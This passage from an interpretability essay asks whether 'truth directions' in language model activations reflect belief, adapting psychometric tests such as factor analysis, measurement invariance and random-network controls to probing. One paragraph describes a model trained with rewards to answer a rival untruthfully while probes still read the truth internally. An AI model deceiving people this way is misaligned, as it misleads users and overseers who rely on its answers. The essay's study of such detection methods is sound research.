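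Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when researchers disable another component. In other cases, several components together represent one variable. Wu and colleagues trained directions for the order of the names in one GPT-2 layer. Swapping a direction trained in any single attention head never produced the expected answer, but swapping one trained in the heads' combined output did about 48 per cent of the time.

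The push may also be too weak, or the test may be unable to detect a change. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards to answer untruthfully when dealing with a rival. A probe could read the truth from its activations perfectly, but pushes along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any strength. The pushes were at most 8.6 per cent of the typical length of an activation. Because the model never answered truthfully without a push, the test could not have detected a push that made it less truthful.

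Some tasks require more than a truth signal could provide. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that a different direction did control whether the models began to refuse a question. A model can always begin a refusal, but it can answer correctly only if it has the particular fact, and pushing its activations towards "correct" doesn't supply that fact.

### Why use does not settle what the direction represents

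When a swap changes the output as predicted both ways, and the controls show no such effect, we have good evidence that the model uses something along that direction for the task. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can provide. It also answers the objection that the direction only summarizes the researcher's data, since the later layers respond to it.

However, a model can also use a feature other than truth. Suppose a model labels statements "TRUE" if most people would agree with them. Swapping its representation of popular agreement between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" would reverse both labels, work equally well for Spanish words, and outperform every random direction. The model would be using the direction, as the experiment indicates, but the direction would represent popular agreement. Mendozza and Søgaard produced reliable changes in behaviour, but their direction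 might also represent something other than truth.

The model's use of a direction also doesn't show that it has one variable for all kinds of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that its general directions affected the model's behaviour, but directions specific to one kind of statement had substantially larger effects. It concludes that general directions may be good enough for monitoring, but reliable control seems to need the specific ones.

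An intervention can help identify what a direction represents only if truth and the alternatives, such as popularity, predict different outputs. A popular misconception that the model judges to be false should lie at the "true" end of a direction that tracks popularity, but at the "false" end of one that tracks the model's own judgement. Moving it to the position of an obvious falsehood would then change the model's later answers in the first case and leave them mostly unchanged in the second.

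## Tests that could refute the belief reading

Principal component analysis returns a dominant direction for any set of activations, even random ones, and training a linear probe always produces the direction that best fits its labels, so finding a direction is not evidence of belief. Evidence of belief comes from testing falsifiable predictions about the direction. Psychologists have developed several such tests for latent variables, and most of them can be adapted to experiments on activations.

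### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

In exploratory factor analysis, researchers let the data determine the factors and interpret them afterwards. In confirmatory factor analysis, they first state how many factors there are and which measurements depend on each. They then estimate the loadings and compare the correlations these imply with the observed correlations, and a poor match counts against the stated model.

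The comparison is informative only if there are more correlations than loadings. Three tests have three correlations, and a one-factor model has three loadings, so it can nearly always fit perfectly. For example, if the correlations are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, loadings of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.49 reproduce all of them. Four tests have six correlations and four loadings, which leaves two conditions the data could violate, known as Spearman's tetrad equations. Ten tests leave 35 such conditions.

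Shalizi argues in *g, a Statistical Myth* that failing a confirmatory test is decisive but passing one is often uninformative, because very different causes can produce the same correlations, as in Thomson's model. Shalizi also complains that researchers who explore data rarely go on to run confirmatory tests. The theory that personality has five main dimensions came from exploratory analysis. It fails confirmatory tests even on questionnaires designed around it, but this has hardly affected its popularity.

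To apply the method to activations, a researcher could train truth probes on ten subjects and run all ten on statements about an eleventh. The prediction would be that one factor explains the correlations among the ten readings, and it would fail if, say, the probes for cities and rivers agreed with each other more than a single factor allows. But probes that read the same activation also share its noise, which can add correlations even if the model has only one variable for truth. A poor fit would therefore show that at least one of two assumptions, a single factor and independent noise, is wrong, but not which. A good fit would be just as likely if all ten probes tracked popular agreement instead of truth.

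### Shifts in proportion to loadings

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) proposes a more demanding test. When one factor fits a questionnaire well, researchers often assume that this factor is what causes, or responds to, everything else they study. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt call this assumption the structural interpretation and show that it has consequences we can check without observing the factor.

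Suppose that each measurement follows Spearman's model, Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, where η is the latent variable, λᵢ is the loading and εᵢ is noise. Let Z be any outside variable, such as a medical treatment. If the structural interpretation is correct, Z is related to the measurements only through η, so once we know η, learning Z tells us nothing more about Xᵢ. The average of Xᵢ in a group with a given value of Z is then λᵢ times the group's average η, plus a constant. When we compare two groups, the constant cancels:

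shift in Xᵢ = λᵢ × shift in η

Because the shift in η is the same for every measurement, dividing each measurement's shift by its loading must give the same number, apart from sampling error.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to a widely used life satisfaction scale, whose five items fit a single factor well. Earlier work had found that high scores on four of the items were associated with a 15 to 28 per cent lower risk of dying in the next four years. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the risk was only 2 per cent lower. The test used data from 12,135 people and rejected the structural interpretation (p = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹). The scale may still be a useful summary, but no single variable behind its items accounts for its relation to mortality.

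This example uses invented numbers to show how researchers could apply the test to activations. A truth readout is any number meant to reflect whether the model takes a statement to be true. Suppose we have three readouts and measure their loadings relative to the first. The outside variable is whether the prompt contains a passage that supports the statement or an unrelated passage.

| Readout | Loading | Shift, first case | Shift ÷ loading | Shift, second case | Shift ÷ loading |
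|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on cities | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probe trained on exam questions | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Log odds that the model answers "True" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The shifts of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 pass, because a rise of 0.5 in one variable would explain all of them. The shifts of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 fail, because all three loadings are positive and a change in one variable can't raise the first readout and lower the third. Perhaps the city probe responds to words that the passage and the statement share.

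The outside variable has to be a change in the text or the situation. If a researcher instead adds αv to the activation, the output of a linear probe with direction w shifts by α(w·v) whatever the model believes, so the test only measures the angle between v and w.

Estimating the loadings from correlations also requires assumptions about the noise, which probes that read the same activation are likely to violate. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt offer a second version of the test that doesn't need loadings, as long as the outside variable has at least three values. We could add a third passage that contradicts the statement, then measure how much the supporting and contradicting passages each shift the readouts relative to the unrelated one. The two sets of shifts should be proportional. If the supporting passage shifts the readouts by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, for example, the contradicting one might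 shift them by −1.0, −0.8 and −0.5, which is −2 times as much. This version is more lenient, because shifts of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 for one passage and −1.0, −0.2 and 0.6 for the other would also pass, although neither set matches the loadings.

Comparing a treatment's effects on test scores with the tests' loadings can reveal some cases where correlations wrongly suggest a single underlying variable. In Thomson's model, a treatment that improved one ability would raise scores only on the tests that use it, so the shifts would not match the loadings. But a treatment that improved every ability equally would raise each score in proportion to the number of abilities the test uses, so the shifts would match. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore recommend testing many treatments and outcomes. Even if the shifts matched every time, the results would only support the existence of a single variable,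 which could be popular agreement rather than belief.

### The same rule for every group

Psychologists who compare groups of people check that a test works the same way in each group, a property called measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper against using human tests on AI, describes the usual procedure. Researchers estimate the parameters that link the latent variable to the answers in each group, and they reject strong invariance if the parameters show a statistically significant difference between groups.

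For a truth probe, the groups could be affirmative and negated statements, different subjects or different languages. Suppose the probe's reading is ν + λτ, where τ is 1 if the model takes the statement to be true and −1 if it takes it to be false. Invariance requires both the loading λ and the intercept ν to be the same in every group. The table shows three hypothetical probes.

| Probe | Affirmative, true | Affirmative, false | Negated, true | Negated, false |
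|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Different starting points | 5 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Reversed loading | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

The probe with different starting points separates true from false statements perfectly within each group (AUROC of 1 in both). Yet it places false affirmative statements above true negated ones, and a cut at zero sorts statements by polarity rather than by truth. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) makes the same point about questionnaires, where researchers can't interpret differences between groups' scores until they have shown that both the loadings and the starting points match.

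The probes of Poulis and colleagues had a reversed loading on negated statements in the early layers but not in the middle ones. Invariance can therefore hold at one depth and fail at another in the same model.

Researchers know whether a statement is true but not whether the model believes it. If a probe separates true statements from false ones less widely for obscure facts than for famous ones, its output may depend less strongly on belief for obscure facts, or the model may know fewer of them. A fair comparison needs groups of statements that the model answers equally well. Otherwise, researchers will mistake the model's ignorance for a failure of the probe.

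Researchers also disagree about how strict the requirement should be. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that some cross-cultural researchers consider strict invariance excessive. One of them, Welzel, created an index of values that fails the requirement across countries, except for its questions on one topic. A small difference in starting points may be harmless in a truth probe too, particularly if researchers can measure and correct it. A reversed loading is much more serious because it swaps true and false.

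### Several traits by several methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which adapts their approach to 56 AI benchmarks, describes three checks:

- Measurements of the same trait should correlate strongly, whatever the method.
- They should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits.
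- Different traits measured by the same method should not correlate more than expected, since a high correlation there suggests that the method itself affects the scores.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the approach to ergonomic assessments, lists a stricter condition. Measurements of one trait by two methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of two traits by one method.

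For activations, the two traits could be a statement's truth and its popularity (how many people would agree with it). The two methods could be a probe on the statement's final token and a probe on the token just before the model answers a question about the statement. The statements would have to include popular misconceptions and surprising truths, so that truth and popularity often differ. The correlations below are invented.

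| Pair of readings | Supports a distinct truth variable | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, by both methods | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Popularity, by both methods | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Truth and popularity, same method | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Truth and popularity, different methods | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the last column, the truth probe agrees more with a popularity probe at the same token than with another truth probe. Both probes at that token may mostly pick up something other than truth or popularity, such as how confidently the sentence is worded.

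*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses similar reasoning to test real probes for concepts other than truth. Let T be the target property and N an unwanted property, or nuisance, each equal to 0 or 1. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every example with T = 1 above every example with T = 0, so both have an AUROC of 1. But changing N alone changes only the second score, so the direct test is to edit the text so that only the nuisance changes and check whether the probe's score changes.

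In one experiment, probes on two models were trained to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. The review's opinion of the food matched its opinion of the service in 90 per cent of the training examples. Several probes for Qwen2.5-7B were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one, but changing only the opinion of the food moved their service scores by 54 to 83 per cent of the distance between positive and negative service. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses in biographies, changing the person's gender moved the scores by 9 to 42 per cent of the distance between the occupations. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect.

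A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict its sensitivity to the nuisance property. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the experiments. Training on data in which the target and nuisance properties were independent mostly removed the systematic effect. When that wasn't possible, choosing the probe that did best on examples where the two properties disagreed reduced the effect wherever it was substantial, and AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average.

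The same experiment on truth would reword statements to make them more or less familiar without changing whether they are true, and check that the probe's readings don't change. Klein warns that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because each edit tests only the nuisance variable that the researcher thought of. The edits also have to change only what they are meant to change. Language models wrote many of Klein's edits, and some changed more than intended.

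### Human personality factors in language models

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, show what can happen when researchers apply a latent variable from one population to another. They gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people and ran the same questionnaires about 400 times on each of three GPT models. One questionnaire covered six broad traits, such as extraversion and honesty-humility, with ten items per trait. The other covered "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

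Average scores suggested that the models had personalities. All three scored higher than the human sample on agreeableness and openness, and GPT-3.5 also scored higher on sadistic cruelty, which could have looked like a safety problem.

Confirmatory analysis gave no support to this interpretation. On the six-trait questionnaire, the expected structure fitted the human answers only moderately well. For GPT-3.5 the analysis produced correlations between factors above 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so Peereboom and colleagues couldn't analyse its answers. They also couldn't test measurement invariance between people and models, as they had hoped, because that requires the structure to hold in each group first.

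They then used exploratory analysis, which did return factors. The human factors largely matched the expected traits, but most of the models' factors were arbitrary, and the largest consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreeing means having less of the trait. *GYROval* cites a possible explanation. In people, scores on normally worded and reverse-worded items have correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, as they should. In language models the correlations are between 0.61 and 0.81, which suggests that the models tend to give similar answers regardless of an item's content. An item's wording therefore had more influence than its content, much as polarity determined the dominant direction in Vicidomini's mixed set of statements.

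Checks that use only total scores can miss this. In people, honesty-humility correlates negatively with the dark traits. The correlations were positive for GPT-3.5 but negative for GPT-4, so someone using only total scores would have concluded that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) had used total scores in a comparison of the kind Campbell and Fiske proposed, and found evidence of validity for some models. The two studies tested different models and questionnaires, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

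Factor analysis needs individuals who differ in the trait, but the 2024 study's 400 answers from one model may be more like one person answering 400 times. If so, the factors found in humans could fail to appear even if the model had stable traits. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the positive correlations for GPT-3.5 would still be hard to explain.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, uses the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. In one example, many of the moral preferences of GPT models reversed when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Truth probes read activations instead of answers, but a researcher can compute a statement's position on a direction whether or not that direction represents belief, just as one can add up a questionnaire's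 scores whether or not they measure anything. The equivalent check would be to change how a statement is presented and see whether its position stays the same.

### Random labels

Other controls test the method instead of the latent variable. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether probes that identify parts of speech read them from the activations or learn them during training. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

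| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

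A good control for a truth probe trained on statements about cities gives each city a random label that applies to every statement about it. If a probe can learn these labels and apply them to new statements about the same cities, then recognising cities could also contribute to its success with the real labels. Randomly labelling each statement would be too weak a control, because a probe that had memorised those labels would fail on new statements anyway.

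*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the method because assigning each word a fixed random label creates an unnatural task that rewards pure memorisation, whereas in real English a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes it harder to compare between models.

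Researchers can also design random labels to test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from activations recorded at different positions in a model's written reasoning. The probes might have learned only which positions had high success rates. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual questions. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

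The same design could test whether a probe tracks truth or popularity. A researcher could group statements by popularity, shuffle the truth labels within each group, and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. If the real probe did no better than the control, popularity could explain its success. Shuffling the labels across all the statements can't test this, because a probe that tracks popularity would easily beat the resulting control.

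### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard analysis, they found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. When researchers test so many spots without correcting for the number of tests, some will appear to respond by chance.

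The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers computed the principal components of its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05, without correction for multiple comparisons). Testing 10 components in each of 32 layers would produce about 16 such results by chance, on average.

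Correction removes the chance results, but a random network can also carry real information from its input. Each word still produces its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with negative reviews. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore compares a trained network with B copies that have random weights. If k of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

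p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number of copies can give a significant result.

Three experiments each compared a trained model with 100 randomised copies. Probes for sentiment did better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The third experiment predicted the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Its word representations alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. This fell to about 38 per cent when the later layers had random weights, and rose slightly when they were trained. By the final layers, training had clearly improved the predictions, though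 by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. A language model described what each direction seemed to respond to, and the researchers scored how well each description predicted that direction's responses. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

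Trained and random networks did differ in the range of tokens their directions responded to. In trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, while in random networks they still responded to one or a few. A random network is therefore a useful control only if the researcher measures something that training should change.

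For a truth direction, the control would repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model that keeps its word representations but has random weights everywhere else. This copy could separate "'Nariz' means 'nose'" from "'Nariz' means 'giraffe'" if animal names appeared mostly in false statements. It should fail on new words once the wording is balanced across true and false statements. If only the trained model succeeds, training produced the separation, but the direction could still track which claims are popular or which sentences are likely, because training teaches those too.

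*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from such requirements because that work is meant to suggest hypotheses. Researchers who treat a plot of principal components only as a reason to run further tests don't need to compare it with one from a random network.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

A direction may also seem to have a clear meaning only because of the texts a researcher happened to examine. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences with the highest values on neuron 221, one coordinate of BERT's final layer. The sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and often began with a date. Those from novels described characters taking things such as documents and business cards out of bags and pockets.

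Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from single neurons, 82 per cent of the sets from random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A direction with no special role in the model therefore looked as meaningful as a neuron. On average, each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

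Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT's activations are arranged. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common, even if the direction has no consistent meaning.

Some directions were consistently related to particular words. For 1.9 per cent of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased in all four datasets. By chance, this would happen for about 1.7 per cent of pairs in a single dataset and almost never in all four.

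A researcher could test a proposed truth direction by finding the statements that score highest and lowest along it in encyclopaedias, forum posts and fiction. The researcher would predict beforehand that annotators who don't know the source will find more false statements at the same end in every collection. If the direction sorted the encyclopaedias by truth but the forum posts by formality, it would be a truth direction only for the encyclopaedias.

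### What each test can exclude

The table lists what a truth direction rules out by passing each test, including the inserted distractors and interventions from earlier sections.

| Test | Explanation it can exclude | Explanations it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory factor analysis | Separate factors that the correlations can reveal | Many overlapping features; one rival feature behind every readout |
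| Proportional shifts | Separate variables that respond differently to the outside variable | One rival feature; separate variables that respond alike |
| Measurement invariance | A decoding rule that changes between the tested groups | A rival feature that matches truth in all of them |
| Several traits by several methods | A named rival trait; effects of a shared method | Rival traits that nobody measured |
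| Edits that change only a nuisance | Dependence on that nuisance | Dependence on any other nuisance |
| Random labels | Memorising by the probe; a named rival, if the labels are shuffled within its levels | Other real features that correlate with truth |
| Random networks | Information already present in the words or the network's architecture | Anything else the model learned, such as popularity |
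| Several datasets | A pattern found in only one collection of texts | A rival feature common to all the collections |
| Inserted distractors | A dominant direction that follows the inserted property | Distractors that occur naturally in the data |
| Interventions with controls | A signal that the model doesn't use for the task | A rival feature that the model does use |
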